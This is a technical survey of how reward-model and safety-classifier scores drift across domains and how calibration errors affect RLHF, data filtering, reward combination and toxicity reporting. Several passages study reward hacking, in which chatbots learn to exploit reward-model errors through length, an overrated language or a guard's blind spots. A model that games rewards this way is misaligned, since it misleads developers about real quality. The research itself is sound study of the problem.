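They then added a constant to Gemma's scores, chosen so that its win rate matched the Elo ratings. They used the corrected scores to label new pairs and trained the reward models further on those pairs. The reward model with the largest mismatch gained 5.2 percentage points of accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions, while the one with the smallest gained 0.2.

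The overvalued chatbots had all been trained with preference optimization, which teaches a chatbot to produce answers that people or reward models prefer. This may have taught them to produce features that reward models score more highly than users value them.

### Process reward models on unfamiliar problems

Developers often read a process reward model's score for a partial solution as the chance that the solution will end in the correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, checked this by having a language model continue each partial solution many times and measuring how often it reached the correct answer. The two process reward models they tested, Qwen-PRM and Shepherd-PRM, often gave scores higher than the measured success rate. The errors were larger when a weaker language model wrote the solution, and larger on recent problems from AIME, a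 US mathematics contest, than on MATH500, which is closer to the training data. Some partial solutions scored near 1 although the language model almost never completed them correctly.

A process reward model is given the problem and the steps so far, but not which language model will continue. The same half-finished proof might have a 90% chance of success with a strong model and 20% with a weak one. A score based only on the text can't be right for both, so it has to be calibrated for the language model that will finish the solution.

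Park and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter for choosing among partial solutions, as long as the order is right. It matters when the score determines how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a probability *C* of at least one success is

*N* = log(1 − *C*) ÷ log(1 − *p*)

rounded up. For a 95% chance of success, a score of 0.5 calls for five attempts. If the true probability is 0.1, five attempts have only a 41% chance of producing a correct answer, and 29 would be needed. To reduce such errors, Park and colleagues trained the process reward models to predict a range of success probabilities and set the number of attempts from its lower end.

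### Optimization moves the text

Training a chatbot against a reward model also creates a new target domain. The chatbot learns to write texts that score high, whether because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. Its texts are therefore overrated more often than those the developer used to test the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing against a reward model affects the quality of answers. Human labels for so many texts would have been too expensive, so they labeled pairs of answers with "gold" scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimized against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, where a chatbot writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy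 score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

For best-of-*n*, the average gold score is *d*(α − β*d*), where the original chatbot's average is set to 0 and the constants α and β depend on the proxy. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the distribution of answers has changed and equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* for best-of-*n*. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back at 0 at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would be 0.99 for the best of 16 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they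 found a similar curve with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

The fall in gold scores requires proxy errors that grow at high proxy scores. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy gives them higher scores even where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to cases like this, outside the proxy's training distribution. Random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, an answer 2 points above average on the proxy score is on average 1 point above average on the gold score. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would therefore still raise the gold score, but only half as fast.

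For a given prompt, best-of-*n* sampling changes how often each score appears, but not the average quality of the original chatbot's answers with that score. Overall average quality can therefore fall only if the answers with the very highest scores are worse than some with slightly lower scores. A normal test set contains few of these top-scoring answers, since an answer in the top thousandth appears only about once per thousand samples. Reinforcement learning can also make the chatbot write answers it would almost never have written before. The same score may then go with a different kind of text, as with the banter and insults that both scored 0.6.

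Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Collecting new labels during training should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a newly trained proxy for each, raises the final gold score by β*d* × log *k*, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances from each round add up.

### What later work adds

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

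In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much additional training data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons *M*, they found the *n* up to 8,192 that gave the highest gold score. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log *M*). If the proportionality were exact, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak gain by only 40%.

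The gain grows slowly because *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M* answers, and if quality is normally distributed, the best of *m* random answers is only about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain can't grow faster than this in their model, even with perfect use of the comparisons. Based on their result, *n* should probably grow roughly in proportion to *M*, because a larger *n* risks overoptimization and a smaller one wastes data. With noiseless labels, √(log *M*) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peaks. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. As in the 2022 study, a reward model defined quality, so the results could be different with human judges.

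Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could work much worse when the reward model and the chatbot came from different families of base models, even if the reward model was accurate on their benchmark. Hong and colleagues reduced extreme rewards with their penalty on a batch's average score. Chatbots trained with the resulting reward model wrote answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which suggests that some of the extra length had earned reward without improving the answers.

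Quality doesn't always fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but best-of-*n* picks the same answers as it would with the true reward. This is also true if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

An error that depends on the answer's language or style is different because the chatbot can change both. Zhou and colleagues warn that a chatbot could learn to get more reward by switching to a language that the reward model scores too highly. Few answers might be in that language before training, but training could make them common.

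## Which steps of an alignment pipeline break when scores drift?

Developers use scores at many steps between collecting web pages and reporting how safe a finished chatbot is. The same drift can be harmless at one step and do serious damage at another, because the steps have different requirements. Some only need scores to rank the answers to one prompt correctly. Others need scores to be comparable across prompts, to be probabilities, or to keep the same false-positive rate (FPR) on every kind of text.

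| Step | What it needs from the score | What drift does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* selection | Order within a prompt | Nothing, if all answers to a prompt shift equally |
| Labelling pairs | Order within a prompt | Nothing, if both answers shift equally |
| Reinforcement learning with rewards normalised per prompt | Relative gaps within a prompt | Nothing, if all answers to a prompt shift equally |
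| Filtering a mixed dataset at one reward cut-off | Comparable levels across prompts | Keeps too many answers to overrated prompts |
| Removing pretraining text above a toxicity score | A fixed FPR on every kind of text | Removes far more harmless text of some kinds than of others |
| Adding up several reward models | Points of a constant size | Gives more weight to the model whose scores spread out |
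| Switching between reward models at a threshold | A probability of harm, or at least comparable levels | Takes the reward from the wrong model |
| Constraining average harm | Comparable levels and a fixed zero | Makes the limit too strict or too lax |
| Reporting a "toxic fraction" | A fixed FPR and true-positive rate (TPR) | Makes a change in the scorer look like a change in the chatbot |

### Where a prompt-wide offset cancels

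If a reward model adds the same C(*x*) points to every answer to prompt *x*, best-of-*n* sampling still picks the same answer, because r(*x*, A) > r(*x*, B) implies r(*x*, A) + C(*x*) > r(*x*, B) + C(*x*). Meta used best-of-*n* sampling to make training data for the language models in *Llama 2* (2023). Its largest model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the answer with the highest reward.

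The label for a pair depends only on the sign of r(*x*, A) − r(*x*, B), so the offset C(*x*) cancels. For its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had an earlier model compare pairs of answers and kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. An offset can't affect that rule, but a change of scale can. If score differences between poems were half as large as they should be, the rule would drop every pair of poems whose difference should have been between 1 and 2.

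DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the chatbot writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Adding C(*x*) to every reward also raises the group mean by C(*x*) and doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Doubling every reward doesn't change them either. The drawback, as *GDPO* (2026) points out, is that a group with rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with rewards of 0 and 2, even if the better answer in the second group met two goals instead of one.

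Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any non-linear transformation of a reward is sensitive to the offset C(*x*), so the offset no longer cancels. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used such a transformation in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, converting a reward model's scores to numbers between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid before running GRPO. If three answers score 2, 0 and −2, the converted scores are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, and the middle answer has an advantage of 0. If the reward model scores all three 5 points higher, the converted scores are 0.999, 0.993 and 0.953. The middle answer now has an advantage of 0.56, so training encourages a mediocre answer.

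Llama 2's training used an older algorithm, PPO, which doesn't compare answers within a group. In theory, an offset still makes no difference, because it changes the score of every possible answer to the prompt by the same amount. But Meta whitened the rewards, which means it subtracted their mean and divided by their standard deviation. If a developer does this over a batch of many prompts, differences in average score between prompts increase the standard deviation and so shrink the differences between answers to the same prompt. In the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested on HelpSteer2, 34% to 64% of the variation was between prompts. Whitening such scores would make the differences between answers 19% to 40% smaller than if every prompt had the same average score. The penalty for moving away from the original chatbot would then count for more than the developer intended.

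If the offset differs between answers to the same prompt, for example because they are in different languages, it can reverse their ranking, and every step in the table can fail.

### One cut-off for a mixed collection

A filter with cut-off *t* keeps an answer if r(*x*, A) + C(*x*) > *t*, or equivalently if r(*x*, A) > *t* − C(*x*), so each prompt effectively has its own cut-off. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a single cut-off passed 23% of a set of English answers and 67% of their Ukrainian translations. Such a filter would make a dataset that was half English and half Ukrainian about three quarters Ukrainian.

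Filters for pretraining data use toxicity scores instead, and they need a false positive rate (FPR) that stays steady across domains. In an invented example, a developer filters 900,000 web pages and 100,000 pages of fiction, all of them harmless, by removing every page above a fixed toxicity score. Novels contain threats, insults and murders, so the FPR is 12% on fiction and only 1% on web pages.

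| | Pages | FPR | Wrongly removed | Share of corpus | Share of wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 900,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 90% | 43% |
| Fiction | 100,000 | 12% | 12,000 | 10% | 57% |

Fiction makes up 10% of the corpus but 57% of the wrongful removals. A developer might accept the overall FPR of 2.1% without looking further, and fiction's share of the corpus falls only from 10% to 9%. But the filter removes the highest-scoring pages, so crime and war novels could lose much more than 12% of their pages while children's books lose almost nothing.

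One alternative is to remove documents by rank. For the open language model *Apertus* (2025), the developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language. They trained every classifier on a half-toxic sample, so the same score could mean different probabilities of toxicity in languages with different base rates. Ranking documents within each language avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

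However, a rank cut removes the same share of every language, however toxic it is. If 10% of the documents in one language were toxic, a 5% cut would leave at least half of them in the corpus. If only 1% of another language's documents were toxic, at least four fifths of those removed would be harmless. In the invented corpus, removing the top 5% of web pages and the top 5% of fiction would treat both kinds equally but delete 50,000 harmless pages instead of 21,000. *Apertus* also applies its cut per language, not per genre, so English novels could still lose more pages than English news.

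### Adding up rewards and limiting average harm

A simple way to train a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless is to add the scores of two reward models. Prompt-wide offsets still cancel when answers to the same prompt are compared, but a change in one model's scale can reverse their ranking. Suppose the helpfulness model scores two answers 2 and 0.5, and the harmlessness model scores them 1 and 2. The totals are 3 and 2.5, so the first answer wins. If the harmlessness model's scores double on medical prompts, the totals there become 4 and 4.5, and the second answer wins.

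*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a language model to turn music into programs, notes that the reward with the highest variance can dominate such a sum, whatever weights the developer intended. It uses *GDPO*'s solution, which normalises each reward separately within the group of answers before adding them. This removes each reward model's offset and scale for that prompt, but it also enlarges meaningless differences. If four answers to a harmless question have harm scores between 0.010 and 0.012, dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives these differences as much influence as the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one.

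Adding raw scores can mislead even when their scales are right. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, answer 1 has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while answer 2 has chances of 45% and 99%. Bradley-Terry scores are log-odds, which add up to 4.39 for both answers. But if the two judgments are independent, the probability of beating the reference on both is 81% for answer 1 and 45% for answer 2.

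They therefore subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which removes C(*x*), and take log σ of each difference before adding. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the original chatbot's scores on that prompt. Chatbots trained on these sums improved more on both goals than chatbots trained on raw sums, though other models judged the answers. The method still needs each reward model's score differences to be accurate log-odds.

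Safe RLHF, which scores harm with a separate cost model, limits harm instead of adding it to the reward. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the rule, training makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping

average cost over all prompts and answers ≤ τ

If a fifth of the prompts are medical and the cost model scores all answers to them 2 points too high, the average cost rises by 0.4. If the average is then above the limit, Safe RLHF increases the weight on cost for every prompt. The chatbot could become more cautious about poems because the cost model overrates the harm of medical advice.

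*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained chatbot meets the limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high probability. But that guarantee is about the cost model's scores, so it doesn't protect against a cost model that drifts on new prompts.

### Llama 2's switch at 0.15

In 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two goals can conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful to the user, for example. During reinforcement learning, each answer needed a single reward, so *Llama 2* combined the two models with a switch. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule was:

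- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to lead to unsafe answers, use the safety score.
- If the safety score is below 0.15, use the safety score.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness score.

Meta then converted the chosen score to log-odds and whitened it. A small change in the safety score can change the reward a lot. Suppose an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.80. If its safety score falls from 0.16 to 0.14, the chosen score switches from helpfulness to safety, and the reward before whitening falls from 1.4 (the log-odds of 0.80) to −1.8 (the log-odds of 0.14).

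Meta reports that on its Meta Safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe (precision), and 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it (recall). The other 45% of the unsafe answers would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone if their prompts had no tag.

The test set came from Meta's safety annotations. Annotators wrote the prompts, with instructions to focus on adversarial ones, and compared two answers to each. In the full safety dataset, both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs and one was unsafe in 18%, so about 44% of answers were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the reported precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 5%.

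But the threshold matters only for untagged prompts, since tagged prompts always use the safety score. Unsafe answers should be much rarer among untagged prompts than in the test set. Suppose 1% of the answers to untagged prompts are unsafe and the error rates stay the same. Of 10,000 answers, the switch would catch 55 of the 100 unsafe ones and about 530 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 9% instead of 89%. The actual false positive rate may have been lower, since harmless answers to ordinary prompts probably look safer than harmless answers to adversarial ones. Meta doesn't report precision or recall for untagged prompts.

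Meta tried to give the safety score a stable level by adding a loss term that used annotators' labels of single answers as safe or unsafe. This raised the recall of unsafe answers at a threshold of 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. Accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so a step that uses only the order of answers would have gained almost nothing. Without the precision at 0.5, we can't tell how much of the higher recall came from lower scores for all answers, including safe ones.

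Meta also checked both reward models against human ratings on a seven-point scale. It found them well calibrated overall and concluded that the reward could be used to measure single answers. It based this on better-rated answers scoring higher on average, which can happen even if typical scores differ widely between prompts.

Meta also trained the helpfulness model using a loss with a margin, which pushed scores towards the two ends of the scale. It recommended more work on reward calibration because PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the scores. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefits diminished.

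### How newer pipelines choose between safety and helpfulness

*DeepSeek-R1* selects a reward model based on which dataset the prompt came from. A safety reward model, trained on single answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe", scores answers to prompts from the safety dataset, and a helpfulness model scores answers to prompts from the helpfulness dataset. The selection doesn't use scores, so drift can't affect it. But an unsafe answer to a prompt from the helpfulness dataset gets no penalty from the safety model.

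Kim and colleagues also choose the reward by the type of prompt, but then apply a fixed threshold. For harmful prompts, they score the chatbot's answer with OpenAI's moderation service, which gives a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. If the highest score is below 0.1, the reward is 1. Otherwise, it is 1 minus that score. Crossing the threshold lowers the reward by only about 0.1, so a small drift matters much less than it did for Llama 2.

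Like Llama 2, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lets a safety judgment change the reward on any prompt. A reward model scores each answer's helpfulness, and the guard's verdict can lower that score. If the answer is unsafe or a refusal, the reward is the lower of its helpfulness score and a fixed value, which is −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. This avoids an odd result of Llama 2's rule, which gave an answer with a safety score of 0.14 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 the higher score, 0.14, because it looked unsafe.

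The effect of the −10 and −5 limits still depends on the level of the helpfulness scores. Suppose an unsafe answer scores 3 and a safe one scores 1. The rule changes 3 to −10, so the safe answer ranks higher. If the reward model scored all answers to this prompt 12 points lower, they would score −9 and −11. The rule would change −9 to −10, and the unsafe answer would rank higher. An offset of 12 is large, but one reward model trained on HelpSteer2 gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a single benchmark.

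*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) awards fixed points instead. An answer to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points if Qwen3Guard judges it safe. For a prompt that is only sensitive, a safe answer earns 0.5 points, and complying with the request earns another 1. Qwen3Guard's verdicts can still drift. Two nearly identical answers to a harmful prompt can differ by 1.5 points if Qwen3Guard judges one safe and the other unsafe.

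OpenAI dropped the hard border for GPT-5. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, one reward model scores an answer's helpfulness *h* from 0 to 1 and another scores its safety *s* from 0 to 1, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*

If *s* drifts by 0.02, the reward changes by at most 0.02. A larger drift can still reverse the order of two answers. An answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 gets a reward of 0.54, which is higher than the 0.50 for an answer with *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. If both safety scores fall by 0.2, the rewards become 0.36 and 0.40. In controlled comparisons, OpenAI's new training made models safer on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. But it also changed the examples that the models learned from, so the reward formula may not explain all of the improvement.

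### The reported share of toxic text

Developers also use thresholds to describe their data and models. Meta chose not to remove toxic text from Llama 2's pretraining data, partly to avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups. It reported that a classifier scored about 0.2% of the sampled English documents at 0.5 or higher. If the classifier had a false positive rate of 0.2% on web documents, it would flag the same share of a corpus with no toxic text. It could also miss many documents that contain toxic passages, because each document's score was the average of its lines' scores. A page with ten lines scoring 0.9 and ninety lines scoring 0.1 averages only 0.18.

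The choice of scorer can change the reported rate severalfold. The Qwen3Guard paper grades its chatbots with two other models, the guard model WildGuard and a large Qwen3 model acting as judge. The table shows the results for the chatbot with reasoning mode off, on prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts.

| Chatbot | Safe answers, according to the Qwen3 judge | Safe answers, according to WildGuard | Refusals, according to WildGuard |
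|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Trained on the guard's verdict alone | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Trained on helpfulness with the two limits | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

One grader rated 13.5% of the answers from the chatbot in the last row unsafe, and the other rated 1.9% unsafe, a sevenfold difference. But both graders ranked the three chatbots in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable here than any of the rates.

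### When one scorer filters the data and grades the model

Qwen3Guard's developers did not use their own guard for the final grades because the chatbot could have learned to exploit the guard's errors. Hartmann and colleagues describe work that used Perspective API for both training and evaluation. Researchers used it to label training data for toxicity classifiers and for methods that steer a chatbot away from toxic text. Google, among others, used it to remove text from pretraining data. The resulting models' toxicity was then measured with Perspective again, often by counting scores above an arbitrary threshold such as 0.7.

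In the invented corpus, the scorer wrongly removes 12,000 pages of fiction, mostly dark and violent scenes, so a model trained on the remaining text learns to write milder stories. Suppose the scorer flags 8% of this model's stories, but would have flagged 12% if the model had been trained on the whole corpus. The developer reports that toxicity has fallen by a third, although neither version of the model wrote anything toxic. The filter's false alarms look like an improvement because the same scorer grades the stories and flags the same kinds of harmless scenes.

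Using the same scorer to filter the data and evaluate the model also hides the cases the filter missed. If the corpus also contained 1,000 pages of hate speech and the scorer flagged only the 600 with open slurs, 400 pages in coded language would remain. The model could learn to write such text, and the scorer would again give it low scores. As the filter removes more of the hate speech that the scorer can detect, reported toxicity gets closer to zero, regardless of how much coded hate speech remains.

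Hartmann and colleagues argue that this loop harms some groups more than others. Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English and texts by or about LGBTQ people, so filtering with it removes more of this writing, and models trained on the result may handle text by or about these communities less well. A test that uses Perspective can't reveal the loss. Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on a review of how researchers used Perspective and on earlier findings about its errors. They don't measure how much the loop changed any particular model.

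Reward models create a similar problem when developers use them to grade the chatbots they helped train. Meta used its own reward models to compare successive versions of Llama 2's chatbot with ChatGPT. It acknowledged that they might favor its chatbot and repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The lead shrank, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. A second scorer helps only if its errors differ from the first one's, and a sample of human labels is a stronger check.

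### The case for fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold requires only one stored number and one comparison per text. A rank cut cannot remove any text until the whole collection has been scored, and separate thresholds for each domain require labels from each domain and a way to identify each text's domain.

Fixed thresholds are also easier to audit. Anyone with the same version of the scorer can check why a system removed a particular page, and the decision doesn't depend on which other pages were in the collection. A rank cut can remove a page that would have stayed in if other pages had scored worse. A fixed threshold also removes more pages when a source really becomes more toxic, while a rank cut keeps removing the same 5% share.

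A shared threshold lets researchers compare results across studies. Hartmann and colleagues, who are highly critical of Perspective, say this comparability encouraged researchers to keep using the tool. If a scorer has the same error rates on two chatbots, the chatbot with more flagged answers also has more harmful answers, even if both reported harm rates are wrong. Equal error rates are a much weaker requirement than calibration, but the scorer's version must also stay the same.

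Sometimes a filter's errors are acceptable. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) removed training examples that were too similar to benchmark questions, using the previous version's similarity threshold of 0.5. In one multilingual dataset, the filter flagged 9,114 examples, and a manual check of 100 suggested that about 71% were translated benchmark questions. In another, almost all the removed examples were unrelated to any benchmark. The paper accepted these false positives as not critical. That is reasonable when other training data can replace the lost examples and a missed benchmark question would inflate the model's test results. It would be harder to defend if the removed examples were most of the corpus's text in one dialect.

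Drift also matters less if the scorer is accurate, because few texts then score near the threshold. If every score in a new domain rises by 0.1, the additional false alarms are the harmless texts that would otherwise have scored within 0.1 below the threshold. The FPR rises by half a percentage point if 0.5% of harmless texts are in that range, and by 15 points if 15% are. A developer can count the texts near the threshold before deployment without knowing which way the scores will drift, although a new domain may have more of them.

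## Can a score be recalibrated for a new domain, and how many labels does it take?

A developer can recalibrate a scorer without retraining it by fitting a map from its old scores to new ones. This is straightforward with plenty of labelled texts from the target domain, but harder when all or nearly all the labels come from the source domain.

### Three common maps

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on a score's log-odds, logit(*s*) = log(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), which are 0 for a score of 0.5 and 2.2 for a score of 0.9. Temperature scaling, which Liu and colleagues tried on guard models, divides them by a constant *T*:

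new score = σ(logit(*s*) ÷ *T*)

Values of *T* above 1 pull scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. A score of exactly 0.5 never moves, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before.

Platt scaling uses two constants:

new score = σ(*a* × logit(*s*) + *b*)

The constant *b* moves all scores up or down. If *a* is 1 and *b* is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old prior odds, Platt scaling is the same as the base-rate correction for label shift. For the earlier move from a half-harmful sample to a platform where 5% of texts are harmful, *b* is log(1/19) = −2.94. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it can't move a score across 0.5.

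For both methods, the developer chooses the constants that give the lowest average log loss on labelled texts. The loss is −log(new score) for a harmful text and −log(1 − new score) for a harmless one.

Isotonic regression finds the new scores with the smallest squared error, without assuming a formula. Its only constraint is that a text with a higher old score never gets a lower new one. For the ten invented texts used earlier to explain the metrics, it gives the three lowest-scoring texts a 0 and the three highest-scoring a 1. The four in between alternate between harmful and harmless, so they all get 0.5. A new text with an old score of 0.92 would then get a probability of 100%, based on only three texts.

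A flexible map like this follows the source's calibration curve closely, which helps only if the target's curve is similar. In 2024, Opitz compared maps for the eleven faithfulness scorers. When the calibration data came from the same kind of text as the target, such as other summaries, isotonic regression averaged 66.9% accuracy and Platt scaling 63.8%. When the data came only from other kinds of text, Platt scaling did slightly better, with 64.0% to isotonic regression's 62.8%.

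### Making the source resemble the target

Importance weighting fits a map on source labels but counts each text according to how common it is in the target:

weight of a text = its frequency in the target ÷ its frequency in the source

In the earlier example of covariate shift, the classifier gave a score of 0.6 to 100 pieces of banter and 200 insults in the source, and to 240 pieces of banter and 60 insults in the target. Dividing the target counts by the source counts gives banter a weight of 2.4 and insults a weight of 0.3. In the source, 20 of the pieces of banter and 160 of the insults were harmful, and each of these groups counts as 48 texts after weighting. The weighted share of harmful texts is therefore 96 out of 300, or 32%, which is the correct probability for the target, and the developer can calculate it without any target labels.

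Afrin and Shihab prove that, with the true weights, the weighted average loss on the source equals the average loss on the target. They assume that people label each text the same way in both domains, that every kind of text in the target also occurs in the source, and that the score depends only on the text.

In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish source texts from target texts. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each and gives a source text a 70% chance of coming from the target, that text's weight is 0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.3. Dong and colleagues note that the method becomes unstable when some weights are very large. Suppose 23 labelled texts each have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 20. That last text would carry nearly half the total weight in fitting the map, and the effective sample size (the squared sum of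 the weights divided by the sum of their squares) would be only 4.4.

### Thirteen judges on eight tasks

Afrin and Shihab tested these methods on LLM judges. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a small language model's answer, and gave the probability that the model's answer was correct. The test covered eight tasks with 40 questions each. They used 24 of each task's questions to fit maps when the task was the source and to test maps when it was the target. The other 16 supplied target labels for the methods that use them.

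A transfer moves one judge from one task to another, and there were 1,176 transfers in total. The eight main judges, open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, account for 448, and repeating these with answers from a second language model added another 448. Four larger judges added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. The table shows the results for the main judges.

| Method | Labels used | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse | Made worse with the second model's answers |
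|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Source task | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | Source task | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
| Isotonic regression | Source task | −0.078 | 33% | 22% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | Source task | −0.052 | 34% | 23% |
| Platt scaling with EM correction | Source task | +0.023 | 49% | 59% |
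| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |

Temperature scaling with 16 target labels did best on both sets of answers. Platt scaling fitted on the source probably did worse than temperature scaling because the intercept *b* depends on how many answers were correct in the source. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope *a* was almost zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same probability. If 90% of the source's answers were correct and only 30% of the target's were, a map that always returned 0.9 would have a Brier score of 0.57 on the target.

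The best method lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 for the raw scores to 0.243, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 0.5 every time. These judges were often very confident but ranked answers little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.61, so much of the gain may come from pulling extreme scores towards the middle.

Stronger judges had more useful raw scores, and calibration maps fitted on another task tended to make them worse. The four larger judges had a raw Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on the source task raised it by 0.018 on average and made 55% of their transfers worse, while Platt scaling with 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. The source map raised its score by 0.052, while 16 target labels lowered it by 0.052 and made no transfer worse. With 16 target labels, the four larger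 judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all averaged about 0.18, well below the 0.25 that a constant answer would score. The audit included only one frontier judge, so the pattern is suggestive but not established.

#### Each correction works when its assumption holds

A correction can fail because its assumption is false or because the code is wrong. To tell these causes apart, Afrin and Shihab simulated domains from twelve judges' real scores, so they knew exactly how the domains differed. The table gives average Brier scores in the simulated target domain. The correction is EM where the base rate changed and importance weighting elsewhere.

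| What differed in the target | Platt scaling alone | With estimated correction | With the true weights or base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of scores, strongly | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mix of scores, mildly | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Meaning of each score | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the simulation with a strong change in the mix, low-scoring answers were correct 75% of the time and high-scoring answers 25% of the time. Platt scaling with a non-negative *a* can't fit a falling curve, so at best it returns roughly the average share of correct answers. Most scores were high in the source and low in the target, so the source's average was wrong for the target. Weighting the source texts corrected this. In the mild case, Platt scaling already fitted the curve well enough that weighting made no difference. When answers with the same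 score were correct at a different rate in the target, no reweighting helped.

The code therefore worked, so importance weighting must have failed on the real tasks because of the data. A classifier could distinguish source questions from target questions almost perfectly (median AUROC 1.0). No source question resembled the target much more than the others did, so after the largest weights were capped, the 24 source questions had nearly equal weights and an effective sample size of 23.9. Afrin and Shihab compared the questions only by their words and two-word phrases. A representation that captured meaning might show more overlap.

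#### Better scores, worse decisions

Afrin and Shihab also simulated a system that accepts an answer if its score is at least 0.5 and otherwise declines to decide, for a fixed penalty of 0.5. They fitted Platt scaling on all tasks except the one being tested. This rescaling moved many scores below the threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Recalibration that lowers the average Brier score therefore doesn't always improve decisions.

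To keep the old decisions, an operator has to apply the same recalibration map to the threshold. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 makes sense if the new scores are accurate probabilities in the target domain, but a map fitted on other tasks can't ensure that. Temperature scaling would not have changed any of these decisions, because it maps 0.5 to 0.5.

#### How far the audit can be trusted

Each task has only 24 test questions, so any single transfer's result is very noisy. The 448 transfers also reuse the same questions, so they contain much less information than 448 separate experiments. The 95% interval for the share of transfers made worse is 18% to 48% for Platt scaling and 0% to 24% for temperature scaling with target labels. Still, temperature scaling with target labels was best or tied for best in all ten random splits of the questions that Afrin and Shihab tried.

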